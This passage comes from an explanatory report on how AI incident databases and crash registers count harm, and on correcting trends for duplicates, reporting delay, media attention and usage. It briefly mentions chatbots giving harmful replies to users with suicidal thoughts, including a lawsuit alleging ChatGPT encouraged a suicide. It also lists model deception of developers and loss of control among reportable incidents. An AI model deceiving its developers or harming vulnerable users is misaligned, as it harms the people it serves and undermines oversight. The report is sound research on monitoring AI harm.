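| Time window | Similarity required | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | High | 133 | 168 | +26% |
| 45 days | Medium | 105 | 121 | +15% |
| 365 days | Low | 84 | 86 | +2% |

Publishing only the middle row would give an increase of 15%, but the other rows show that the increase depends heavily on the settings. The second year may have had more follow-up stories, which the program counted as new incidents when the window was short. Or it may have had more events of the same kind, such as deepfake scams, which the program wrongly merged at the loosest settings. The researcher can check these explanations by reading some of the pairs that the program merges at the loosest settings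 but not at the strictest.

A researcher could reasonably report 105 incidents in the first year, with a range of 84 to 133 across the settings tested. The true number could lie outside this range, which isn't a confidence interval. For example, if the language model can't tell two scams apart, it may join them at every setting. The researcher should choose the main setting by its performance on a hand-checked sample before looking at the trend, to avoid favoring the setting with the most striking result.

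In other cases the increase will be about the same at every setting. Matching errors are then a less likely explanation, though the increase could still come from journalists reporting a larger share of incidents.

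## Finding which incidents go unrecorded

Editors and matching programs work only with incidents that somebody has reported, so anyone judging a trend also needs some idea of which incidents never reach a database.

### Six filters between a harm and its record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the way into a public database as a funnel with six filters:

1. Detection: the harm is of a kind that someone can notice.
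2. Attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Recording: somebody documents it, and the document survives.
4. Disclosure: the document reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the event fits the database's definition.

A fatal robotaxi crash gets through most of these easily. Witnesses notice it at once, and the empty driver's seat leaves little doubt that automation was involved. The car's sensors and the police record the crash. A regulator opens an investigation, newspapers report it in English, and a death fits every database's definition of an incident.

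Mengesha and colleagues contrast such cases with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. A rejected applicant sees only her own refusal and may blame her finances. The bank's files might reveal the pattern, but nobody outside the bank reads them. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist hears of the case, and the bank eventually replaces the model. Even if a local paper reported the pattern, a database editor might file the article as an issue rather than an incident because it described no specific event.

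Some harms fall between these extremes because somebody documents them but the information doesn't readily become public. Examples include discrimination that comes to light only through a lawsuit and incidents that governments keep quiet for national security reasons.

The reporting probability is the chance that an incident passes all six filters. The rates below are invented, and each applies only to incidents that passed the filters above it.

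| Filter | Dramatic harm: pass rate | Left from 1,000 | Diffuse harm: pass rate | Left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95% | 950 | 70% | 700 |
| Attribution | 90% | 855 | 60% | 420 |
| Recording | 95% | 812 | 75% | 315 |
| Disclosure | 90% | 731 | 60% | 189 |
| Capture | 80% | 585 | 50% | 95 |
| Scope | 95% | 556 | 80% | 76 |

The dramatic harm is at most 1.6 times as likely as the diffuse one to pass any single filter, but it is over seven times as likely to end up in the database. If both were equally common, 88% of the records would be about the dramatic kind.

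Small changes also compound over time. If each pass rate for the diffuse harm rose by a tenth (from 70% to 77% at detection, for example), the database would gain 77% more records of that harm even if the harm itself had not increased. No single improvement would attract much notice.

Multiplying average pass rates gives the wrong answer when the same people's cases tend to pass several filters. Suppose half of the victims of some harm are well-connected English speakers, whose cases pass disclosure and capture 90% of the time each, while the other half's cases pass each filter 10% of the time. The average pass rate is 50% at each filter, which suggests that 25% of cases pass both. In fact 41% do, and 99% of those involve the well-connected half, so the database would hold many cases but very little about what happened to the other half.

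### What journalists cover

AIM draws on what the OECD calls reputable international news outlets, and most AIID submissions are news articles too. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) warn in *From Incidents to Insights* that the incidents the media covers are likely to be surprising or controversial. A type of failure can therefore disappear from the news because it has become ordinary.

Coverage of robots may be an example. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, used software to group the AIID's reports by topic. Robots and self-driving cars were among the main topics from 2015 to 2018. Reports about self-driving cars kept increasing after that, but reports about robots declined significantly, and by 2019 attention had moved towards systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a change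 in what interested journalists, but the reports can't show whether robots also became safer.

The same analysis found that the AIID took in fewer reports in 2022. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a limitation in data collection rather than a real decline, but they don't explain the limitation. If they are right, 2022 is a poor starting point for a trend, and the rise that TIME reported from 2022 to 2024 starts there. Suppose a database recorded 80 incidents in a year when it would normally have recorded 100, and then recorded 120 the next year. The published rise would be 50%, but consistent collection would have given 20%. To fill such a gap later, editors have to search for the old incidents and add them.

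In its February 2026 study of AIM's data, the OECD found that some of its 14 themes took up a growing share of coverage, some took up a declining share, and others came and went. A theme's share of coverage can fall while the number of stories about it grows, because the shares must add up to 100%. If privacy accounts for 20 of 100 incidents in one year and 30 of 200 in the next, its share falls from 20% to 15% even though the number of privacy incidents has risen by half.

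The OECD has also compared incidents with AI news as a whole. Its *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference presentation from January, reports that the number of reported incidents was rising while their share of AI-related events remained stable. The OECD states on AIM's front page that the share has fallen, possibly over a different period. Either way, reported incidents have grown no faster than AI news in general. This would happen if journalists were writing more about AI, or if greater use of AI increased both harm and ordinary AI news.

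Databases can affect the news coverage they later collect. In one case described in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the AIID called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model" in a blog post. Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale. An article like that may lead other newspapers to look for similar cases. Volunteers then submit the new stories to the database, and the next blog post can report a further increase.

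Richards and colleagues examined 962 AIID incidents, which had between 1 and 58 reports each, and concluded that the number of reports doesn't show how much attention an incident received. A single prolific submitter often supplies many of the reports for an incident. One such submitter said they stopped searching when new articles added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time. A list of the "most reported" incidents could therefore mainly reflect how long volunteers searched. For example, if two incidents each received 50 articles, and a volunteer spent an evening on one and five minutes on the other, the first might have 20 reports and the second two.

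### Who submits, who discloses and who stays silent

Of the AIID's 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people and the other 934 from an unknown number of anonymous contributors. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit an incident after coming across an article about it, rather than searching for incidents. Some also set up keyword alerts or use language models and Google Translate to find stories in other languages. The database's coverage therefore depends heavily on what a small group of people happens to read.

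The interests of a few submitters can create a category of incidents. Richards and colleagues found seven AIID incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings. They caution that sampling bias may explain this concentration, because a small team of database editors had submitted many of the reports. Seven records are enough to make gunshot detection look unusually troublesome, even if other police tools fail just as often but go unrecorded because nobody on the team follows them.

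An editor's decision to search in one region can change the totals for earlier years. Almost all of the AIID's news reports are in English, so Atherton began searching news outlets and fact-checking services in the Balkans and southeastern Europe for incidents the database had missed. Atherton reported in May that the 109 records editors added from February to April 2026 include a fake video of the footballer Luka Modrić from 2023 and six medical scams in Croatia and Bulgaria from 2024. Those six scams alone add 2% to 3% to the AIID's total for 2024.

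Recorded incidents in Croatia and Bulgaria rose because somebody read their newspapers, not because the countries had suddenly become more dangerous. A map of recorded incidents by country reflects where people have looked as well as where harm has occurred, so a country with no records may just not have been searched.

Companies know things about their systems that journalists can't, but they don't notice every failure. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Monitoring is also unlikely to reveal harm that happens after a user closes the program, such as surgery that goes wrong because of a false medical note.

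Even when a company notices a problem, it may have reasons to keep quiet. AIID record 1375 concerns an allegation that OpenAI didn't alert Canadian police after ChatGPT had flagged violent chats before a school shooting in British Columbia. Companies have more reason to speak when they are the ones harmed. Record 1395 concerns Anthropic's statement that three Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to copy the capabilities of its Claude models.

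A company that discloses problems can end up with more recorded incidents than one that doesn't. In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The AIID has a record based on an OpenAI statement about such users. Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026, so the AIID couldn't have had a record of this kind for Gemini, however many of its users had such conversations.

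The AIID has tried to get more information from companies by collecting their official responses to incidents. Richards and colleagues found that about 97% of the 163 reports editors had tagged as responses didn't meet the database's own definition. Most recorded what victims, parents, legislators or journalists had done, so for most incidents the public account comes from people outside the company.

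Litigants have the opposite incentive. Someone who sues an AI company has to argue that its product caused the harm, and they do so in a court filing that journalists can find. The AIID's record of a Colorado man's death in November 2025 is about a lawsuit, filed two months later, which alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Lawsuits can therefore reveal private harms that no reporter would have discovered, but they can also overstate AI's part in a death that had several causes. People are also more likely to sue when the harm is large enough to justify a lawyer's fees and the defendant can pay. Thousands of people who each lost a small amount through a biased algorithm may never sue, and a private settlement before anyone files a case may leave no public record.

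Many victims would rather nobody knew what happened to them. Someone who reports a fake nude image of themselves may cause more people to look for it, and someone who sent money to a scammer posing as a celebrity may be too embarrassed to tell their family. An employee harmed by scheduling software may not want to criticise their employer in a newspaper.

A case at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, shows how much vocal victims and families can affect whether an incident is recorded. Students had circulated AI-generated nude images of girls in private group chats. The police never recovered any of the images, and the case might easily have ended there. But parents wrote to one another, organised meetings and demanded action from the school, and the story reached British newspapers. Editors tagged 21 reports on it as responses. A similar incident could have happened at a school where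 the families chose privacy, and no database would show it.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend prevalence surveys and data from the platforms for harms that are this private or have become very common. A survey asks a sample of people whether something has happened to them, so it can include victims who would never contact a journalist. Some victims will still decline to answer, but the result doesn't depend on which stories were newsworthy.

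### Comparing the press with a crash register

A more direct way to find missing incidents is to compare a news-based database with a list that companies must supply by law. California has such a list for self-driving cars. Companies that test them on public roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and must report the miles driven each year. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from the AIID.

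The two series overlap from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, although the paper gives 85. Companies reported at least one collision to the DMV in every month, and as many as 22. The AIID had at most four incidents in any month and none in more than half of the months.

The AIID series didn't rise and fall with the DMV series either. The correlation between them was 0.123, where 1 would mean they moved in perfect proportion and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship. Because news can lag behind events, the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months, but the highest correlation was only 0.199 and wasn't statistically significant.

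Abraham and colleagues then sorted the months in each series into six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of only 0.062.

They also used software to look for lasting shifts in the level of each series.

| Shift | DMV collisions | AIID incidents |
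|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | yes | no |
| February 2021 | yes | yes |
| December 2021 | yes | no |
| October 2022 | no | yes |
| August 2023 | yes | no |
| November 2024 | yes | yes |

The AIID's monthly count, which is based on press reports, does not show three of the five shifts in the DMV data. Abraham and colleagues think these probably reflect changes in testing during the pandemic and the suspension of operations by Cruise, a robotaxi company.

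Something other than biased coverage could explain such a poor match. The DMV's reports don't cover Tesla crashes with a human driver supervising or events outside California. The AIID series seems to include both, because the researchers exclude them only at a later stage.

The AIID's monthly numbers are also so small that chance matters a great deal. Suppose journalists covered a random share *p* of collisions, with no preference for dramatic ones. If the monthly number of collisions has mean *m* and variance *V*, the expected correlation is:

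**correlation = √( pV / (pV + (1 − p)m) )**

With ten collisions in an average month, a standard deviation of five (so *V* is 25) and 6% of collisions covered, the correlation would be about 0.37. So even unbiased reporting would have produced a series that only loosely followed the real one. The measured 0.123 is lower, but with so few months of data the true value could be as high as about 0.33. Biased coverage and mismatched scope probably weakened the correlation, but much of the weakness may come from the AIID having too few cases per month.

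That explanation doesn't make the monthly counts any more useful, but it suggests that a count over several years, or of a more common type of incident, might work better.

Reading the reports worked better than counting them. Abraham and colleagues set aside the Tesla cases, concentrated on California and used what they knew about the industry. They were able to identify from AIID records alone the arrival of the robotaxi company Waymo in 2016, Cruise's expansion in June 2022 and its departure after an accident in October 2023. They had already analysed the DMV data, so this wasn't a blind test. Still, articles about crashes often include information that a count leaves out, such as that a company has just started a service or lost its permit.

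### Estimating what two databases both missed

Few kinds of AI harm have a register like California's. If two databases collect incidents separately, however, their overlap can give a rough estimate of how many incidents exist. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. For incidents the formula is:

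**estimated total = (incidents in A × incidents in B) / incidents in both**

Suppose database A has 200 incidents, database B has 300, and 60 are in both. B contains 30% of the incidents in A. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 1,000. The databases hold 440 different incidents between them, so 560 are in neither.

The calculation assumes that being in A makes an incident no more likely to be in B. This is doubtful for the AIID and AIM, because Mengesha and colleagues think the two probably draw on many of the same sources. If both databases relied on the same newspapers and the overlap were 120 rather than 60, the estimate would be 500 incidents instead of the true 1,000.

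Missed matches have the opposite effect. If software recognised only 45 of the 60 shared incidents, the estimate would rise to 1,333, so a researcher should check the matches by hand first. Even then, the estimate is best read as a minimum, because a harm like the postcode discrimination has almost no chance of entering either database, and the calculation can't account for it.

### What AI laws require companies to report

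Mandatory reporting could reveal incidents that journalists don't cover, but the main AI laws require companies to report incidents only in limited circumstances.

Under the EU AI Act, providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" report to the EU's AI Office. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents. The Act's rules take effect in stages, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for high-risk systems. The number of reports in the early years will therefore depend partly on when the rules take effect.

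Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine the reports. If a hospital's system uses a general-purpose model and a patient dies, the system's provider might report to a national authority and the model's provider to the AI Office. The two reports would describe the same death, but there would be no common list to reveal the overlap.

California's SB 53 applies to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include the deception of developers mentioned earlier, harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. An invented entry in a patient's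 notes or a voice-cloning scam wouldn't qualify. The office must produce an anonymised summary every year from 2027, but companies don't have to publish their reports.

New York's RAISE Act, which uses the same definition, takes effect in 2027. Anyone who adds the two states' figures could then count the same incident twice, and the combined total could rise that year just because a second state had started collecting reports.

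As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones. Some researchers want governments to accept voluntary reports from the public as well, which could reveal harms that no company notices. Sidhu and colleagues note that little work has addressed how to help people with limited technical knowledge make such reports.

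These laws may still help regulators respond to particular disasters, but they won't provide a public count of everyday AI harm because most of it falls outside their scope.

### A mandatory register with changing rules

The United States has a reporting rule for cars that does produce public data. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, issued it in 2021 under ordinary vehicle-safety law. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires the companies it names to report certain crashes if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. It covers automated driving systems, which are meant to drive without human involvement, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver pays attention.

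NHTSA publishes the data every month, so researchers don't have to rely on news coverage to learn about crashes. But a company can report only the crashes it knows about. Self-driving cars usually record crashes in detail and send the data to the company. Many Level 2 cars belong to private owners and transmit little data, so the manufacturer may hear about a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the driver-assistance system was on.

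Suppose two manufacturers' cars each have 100 reportable crashes. One manufacturer receives data from its cars and learns of 90, while the other relies on customers to report crashes and learns of 20. The first manufacturer's cars appear 4.5 times as dangerous because it has better equipment for detecting crashes. NHTSA warns that this can happen.

The register isn't entirely independent of the press either. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that a company has "notice" of a crash when it learns of it from any source, including media reports and lawsuits. If a manufacturer's cars send back little data, a newspaper article may prompt the official report.

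The rules also changed on 16 June 2025. A self-driving car crash that causes minor damage now has to be reported only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, the car was the only vehicle involved, or the car struck something. NHTSA wanted to remove many of the cases in which another vehicle bumps into a stationary self-driving car. Serious crashes must still be reported, including those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involve a pedestrian or cyclist being hit.

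The same amendment cut the number of reports per crash. Previously, several companies, such as a car's manufacturer and its operator, might each have to report the same crash, and they had to file updates at set intervals even if they had learned nothing new. Now one company's report is generally enough unless another has different information, and companies file updates only when they have something to add.

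In an invented example, there are 100 crashes in the year before the change and 100 identical ones in the year after it.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 100 | 100 | none |
| Crashes that companies must report | 100 | 75 | −25% |
| Extra reports from a second company | 30 | 5 | −83% |
| Updates to earlier reports | 50 | 20 | −60% |
| Total filings | 180 | 100 | −44% |

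Someone who counted filings would conclude that crashes had fallen by 44%. If they removed the repeated filings, they would still find a false fall of 25%, because the missing crashes were too minor to report under the new rule. The distortion would also differ between companies, since a company whose cars often get bumped while waiting at traffic lights would benefit more from the rule change.

Researchers can avoid most of this by comparing only crashes that were reportable under both versions of the order, such as those where someone died or an air bag went off. To remove repeated filings, they can keep the latest version of each report and use the "Same Incident ID", which NHTSA assigns to link reports about the same crash. NHTSA warns that the ID can be missing or wrong when a report lacks details such as the vehicle's identification number.

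Matching the register to news reports is harder. NHTSA gives only the month and year of each crash and withholds part of the vehicle's identification number. Companies can also ask it to keep their description of the crash confidential. If a robotaxi company has two similar collisions in one city in the same month, a researcher may be unable to tell which one a newspaper covered.

Critics of the order disagree with NHTSA about how much it should collect. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objected that the 2025 amendment dropped some reports without doing much about companies that report too little. In 2026, NHTSA rejected requests for broader reporting and said that requiring companies to report near misses would add to their burden. Its investigators had found minor collisions less useful than serious ones, and it describes the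 order as an early-warning mechanism for safety defects. Its approach is reasonable for that purpose, but it means that NHTSA isn't trying to produce a consistent count when it decides what to collect.

The order also doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far these travel, so the register includes no measure of exposure. NHTSA is planning a permanent rule to replace the order, and Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* quotes the agency as considering whether to require both figures.

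## Correcting a trend for delay, attention and use

An analyst can't read monthly incident counts as a trend in harm, even after settling the definitions and removing the duplicates. Editors haven't finished adding the newest incidents, journalists pay more attention to AI in some months than in others, and the number of people using AI keeps growing. Each problem has its own correction, and correcting for delay comes first because the later steps compare recent months with older ones.

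### Recent months are incomplete

In a database that dates incidents by when they happened, such as the AIID, the newest months look too quiet. The correction is a division:

**corrected count = recorded count / share of incidents normally recorded by that age**

If editors have normally entered 60% of a quarter's incidents by three months after the quarter ends, and the database holds 30 at that point, the corrected count is 30 / 0.6 = 50. The table applies this correction to an invented snapshot from the end of June 2026.

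| Quarter | Months since it ended | Recorded | Normally recorded by then | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 12 | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 9 | 45 | 90% | 50 |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 6 | 40 | 80% | 50 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 3 | 30 | 60% | 50 |

The recorded counts fall by 40%, while the corrected counts don't change. The 100% in the first row means all the incidents that editors normally add within a year, so the corrected counts still leave out any added later.

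The percentages come from older snapshots of the database. If it held 24 incidents for a past quarter after three months and 40 after a year, the three-month share was 60%. An analyst should use only quarters that ended at least a year ago. More recent quarters are still missing incidents that will take, say, ten months to be added, so they make the editors look faster than they are.

Abraham and colleagues corrected two AIID series in this way. For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median delay was one day and the mean was 17 days, and 97.7% of incidents appeared within four months. They therefore adjusted only the last four months, multiplying the newest month's count by up to five. A factor of five means that only a fifth of the month's incidents have arrived, so one extra news story adds five incidents to the corrected count. Six records would become 30, but chance could easily have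 produced three or nine records, giving a corrected count of 15 or 45.

Incidents involving self-driving cars took much longer, 170 days on average. Abraham and colleagues adjusted the last six months of that series, on the grounds that 95% of incidents had appeared by then. But the delay curve they fitted to the same data implies that only about 82% appear within six months and 88% within a year, so counts for earlier months could still be well short of complete.

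A median delay of one day also suggests that they measured the time until the first article, not the time until an editor created a record, which can be much longer. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) already covered 2024 when it was last updated on 8 April 2025, using figures from that year's AI Index. If the AI Index's count of 233 incidents for 2024 dates from then, the database held at most 88% of the 265 that a newspaper found there in July, even though most of those incidents were already more than four months old in April. Anyone who counts database records needs to know the full delay until entry, and can measure it by comparing snapshots.

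The division also assumes that editors keep working at the same pace. Suppose an extra editor joins, and the three-month share rises from 60% to 75%. A quarter with 60 incidents then has 45 records after three months. Dividing by the old 60% gives an estimate of 75 incidents, which is 25% too high.

A simpler method is to leave out the newest months. The software that Mengesha and colleagues built to search the databases excludes the most recent three months by default. This avoids multiplying small numbers by large factors but makes the trend less current. Three months would not be long enough for the self-driving cars.

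None of this works for AIM, which dates incidents by publication. AIM counts a late story about an old event in the month the story was published, so dividing by a completeness figure would inflate a count that may already be too high. The remedy is to find out when the events happened. In Abraham and colleagues' self-driving car data, dating incidents by event instead of by report turned a falling trend into a rising one.

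### Adjusting for media attention

After correcting for delay, Abraham and colleagues tried to separate the growth of deepfake harm from the growth of interest in deepfakes. They had 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They used a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several other quantities at once. Here the outcome is the number of incidents in a month:

**log(expected incidents) = baseline + time trend + 0.633 × media attention + log(exposure)**

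Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers used the GitHub stars of eight popular face-swapping and voice-cloning tools as a stand-in for exposure. GitHub is a site where programmers share software, and users can star a project to bookmark it. The researchers added up the stars and halved the value of each one every 24 months to reflect the tools going out of date. Exposure enters the equation as an *offset*, and this assumes that twice the exposure brings twice the incidents.

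Media attention is the monthly volume of Google searches for "deepfake", measured in standard deviations from its average. The time trend has a linear and a squared term, so it can speed up or slow down.

In the Poisson model, the simplest model for counts, the expected count determines how much the counts vary. Deepfake incidents come in bursts, and their counts varied 1.85 times as much as that model predicts. The researchers therefore used a *negative binomial* model, which has an extra parameter for this added variation.

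Because the equation uses logarithms, adding 0.633 on the right multiplies the expected number of incidents by e^0.633, or 1.88. A month in which searches are one standard deviation above average should have 88% more recorded incidents than a month with average searches and the same exposure and trend. To correct for attention, an analyst would divide that month's count by 1.88, so 15 incidents would become about eight.

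The estimate is very uncertain. Its p-value is 0.121, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and its standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.85 to 4.2. The corrected count for the month with 15 incidents could range from 4 to 18.

The evidence for an effect of attention may be somewhat stronger than this suggests. A burstiness setting of 0.5 fitted the data best, but the researchers chose 1.5 because lower values left too little variation for the next step of their analysis. At 1.5, the counts varied only about half as much as the model predicted, so its error margins are too wide. A rough rescaling lowers the p-value to about 0.03.

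Abraham and colleagues next searched for lasting shifts in "media-adjusted excess risk", their term for the gap between the observed count and the model's prediction. They found a shift in March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged, and the signal stayed higher for the remaining 43 months. When they repeated the analysis with stars losing half their value over 6, 12 or 24 months, the shift came earlier, between September 2021 and February 2022. They connect the March 2022 date with the release of tools such as Roop, although in their own list of tools they credit Roop with an explosion of interest in 2023.

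The signal's name is also misleading, because the prediction includes the time trend as well as attention and exposure. Subtracting it therefore removes steady growth in deepfake harm along with the effect of the media. The remainder shows when incidents exceeded a smooth curve. To correct a trend for attention, an analyst should divide by the attention factor alone and leave the time trend in the data.

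The exposure measure counts stars, so it misses people who make deepfakes with a commercial app. It also partly measures attention again, because a project can collect thousands of stars by going viral. The researchers rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100, which limits its growth to a factor of ten however fast the stars accumulated. These choices affect the result for recent months. From February to September 2025 the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the series, yet the adjusted signal was close to its long-run average because the stars had multiplied as well. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal.

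### When incidents cause the attention

Even with perfect data, there is a more basic problem: if harm drives attention, correcting for attention removes part of the harm. People search for "deepfake" because something has happened. The fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024, for example, were a real incident and produced a worldwide spike of interest.

Suppose the AIID records 10 deepfake incidents in one month and 20 in the next, while searches rise from their average to one standard deviation above it. Two quite different explanations fit these numbers.

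| | Incidents that happened | Reporting probability | Recorded | After dividing by the attention factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Second month, if harm doubled | 40 | 50% | 20 | 10.6 |
| Second month, if reporting doubled | 20 | 100% | 20 | 10.6 |

If only reporting doubled, the correction gives nearly the right answer. But if harm doubled and people searched more because of it, the correction reduces a 100% increase to 6%. The records and the search data are identical in both cases, so no regression on them can distinguish the two. Abraham and colleagues accept that no adjustment can perfectly separate the spread of deepfake harm from how vigilantly people look for it.

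An analyst could publish both the uncorrected and the corrected series. The uncorrected one assumes that incidents caused all the extra searches, and the corrected one assumes that they caused none. If the factor of 1.88 is about right, the true trend probably lies between them. A measure of attention that doesn't respond to incidents would be even better. An analyst could search the same newspapers with the same effort every year, or count only events so serious that the press would have covered them in any year. Fatal events come closest to this, but there may be too few of them to show a trend.

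Attention can also fall while harm continues. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, points out that publicity brings in more reports but individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests, without measuring it, that the second effect is much stronger. If that is right, recorded incidents increasingly understate the harm, and dividing the count by an attention factor makes the error worse.

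The two effects may also apply to different kinds of incident at the same time. The editors of the AI Incident Database (2026) write that deepfake scams are prominent in the news and that their intake reflects this. False entries in patients' notes may be losing their novelty in the same month. A single attention factor for the whole database would then correct one of the two counts in the wrong direction.

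### Incidents as a share of AI news

Dividing incidents by the amount of AI news is a cruder way of correcting for attention. The OECD (2026) reported in January that this share was stable, meaning that AI news overall grew about as fast as AIM's incident count. That is a good reason to doubt that the rising count, by itself, means AI has become more dangerous.

The denominator of the share counts news events that carry a tag such as "generative AI", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition", not uses of AI, so the share isn't a rate of harm. The OECD analyses about 1,000 of these events a day. Suppose they double to 2,000 a day while incidents and hazards double from 30 to 60. The share is 3% both times, but the number of reported incidents per use is unchanged if the use of AI has also doubled, twice as high if use has stayed the same, and half as high if use has quadrupled.

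The share also depends on what else is in the news. A wave of articles about AI companies' stock prices or new products lowers it, even if no system has become safer. Financial news can also raise it if the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) classifies the story as a hazard. In early December 2026, AIM's front page listed a fall in the price of Bitcoin as two separate hazards, linking the fall to fears that AI could break the currency's encryption.

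### From incidents to harm per use

To find out whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use, an analyst has to estimate how much people use it. Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm shows how much the answer can depend on that estimate. The table compares every measure they obtained for the United States.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
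| Harmful conversations in those records | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | × 5,000 or more |
| Matching AIM records | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| AIM cases left after cleaning | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations at risk | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful share of conversations at risk | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The second row exists because one AIID record can describe many instances of harm. The researchers had a language model estimate a range for each record and added up the ranges. Nearly all of the 2025 total comes from two composite narratives, neither of which describes a distinct event in 2025, as a report of a death would. One is OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other is an assessment of chatbot characters apparently designed to promote harm.

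Most of the 77 AIM records for 2025 were about physical self-harm or the lawsuits that followed, or were general articles on how chatbots respond to people in distress. Removing the general articles and duplicates left only three cases, with four victims in total.

Since the databases could supply only a minimum, Mengesha and colleagues built their estimates from other sources:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025, and filled in the missing months with straight lines.
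2. They assumed that 18% of these users were in the United States, and scaled the result up using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots at the start of 2024 and 243 million at the end of 2025.
3. They multiplied by 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the weekly share of users with signs of suicidal intent. Over each year this adds up to the 4 million and 12 million conversations at risk.
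4. They multiplied by the share of replies to such users that fell short of OpenAI's standards. From OpenAI's published comparisons they put this at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

Harm per exposure therefore fell to 1.7 / 3, or about 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7, but gives nearly the right result.)

### Testing the estimate

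Many of the doubtful inputs do not affect the 0.56. The 18% and the 0.15% multiply both harm and exposure, so they cancel in the ratio of harm to exposure. If the real share of users at risk was 0.3% rather than 0.15%, there were twice as many harmful conversations in both years, but the harmful share was the same.

Errors in the number of users cancel less completely. The estimate of 243 million weekly users is almost equal to the 249 million American adults who use the internet, so it probably counts some people more than once because they use several chatbots. If the true figure was 160 million, exposure grew by a factor of about 2.2 instead of 3, and harm per exposure still fell, to about 0.59.

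What the result does depend on is OpenAI's grading of its own models. Rebuilding the calculation from the published inputs shows how.

| Period | Conversations at risk | Harmful share | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.3 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |

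The harmful share was constant for 19 months and then dropped twice, first when OpenAI released GPT-5 and again when it updated the model. About four-fifths of the harmful conversations in 2025 took place before the first drop. On these figures, harmful conversations rose from roughly 130,000 a month in January 2024 to 640,000 in July 2025 and were back at 130,000 by December. The yearly totals do not show this rise and fall. Mengesha and colleagues concede that, with their method, a spike that reverses within one period appears as a steady change.

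OpenAI's grades come from conversations it describes as "challenging". Chatbots may do better in ordinary conversations about suicidal thoughts, in which case the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million harmful conversations are far too high. The improvement could also be smaller. If only one conversation in ten is challenging, and chatbots fail in 5% of the others in both years, the harmful share falls from 10.5% to 7.8%. Harm per exposure then drops to 0.74 of its earlier level rather than 0.56, and the number of harmful conversations more than doubles, from about 420,000 to 940,000.

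Two further gaps concern the models. OpenAI published no grades for any model older than GPT-4o, released in May 2024, so the 60% for the first months of 2024 is a guess. Models can also get worse over long conversations, and many of the deaths reported in the news followed thousands of messages.

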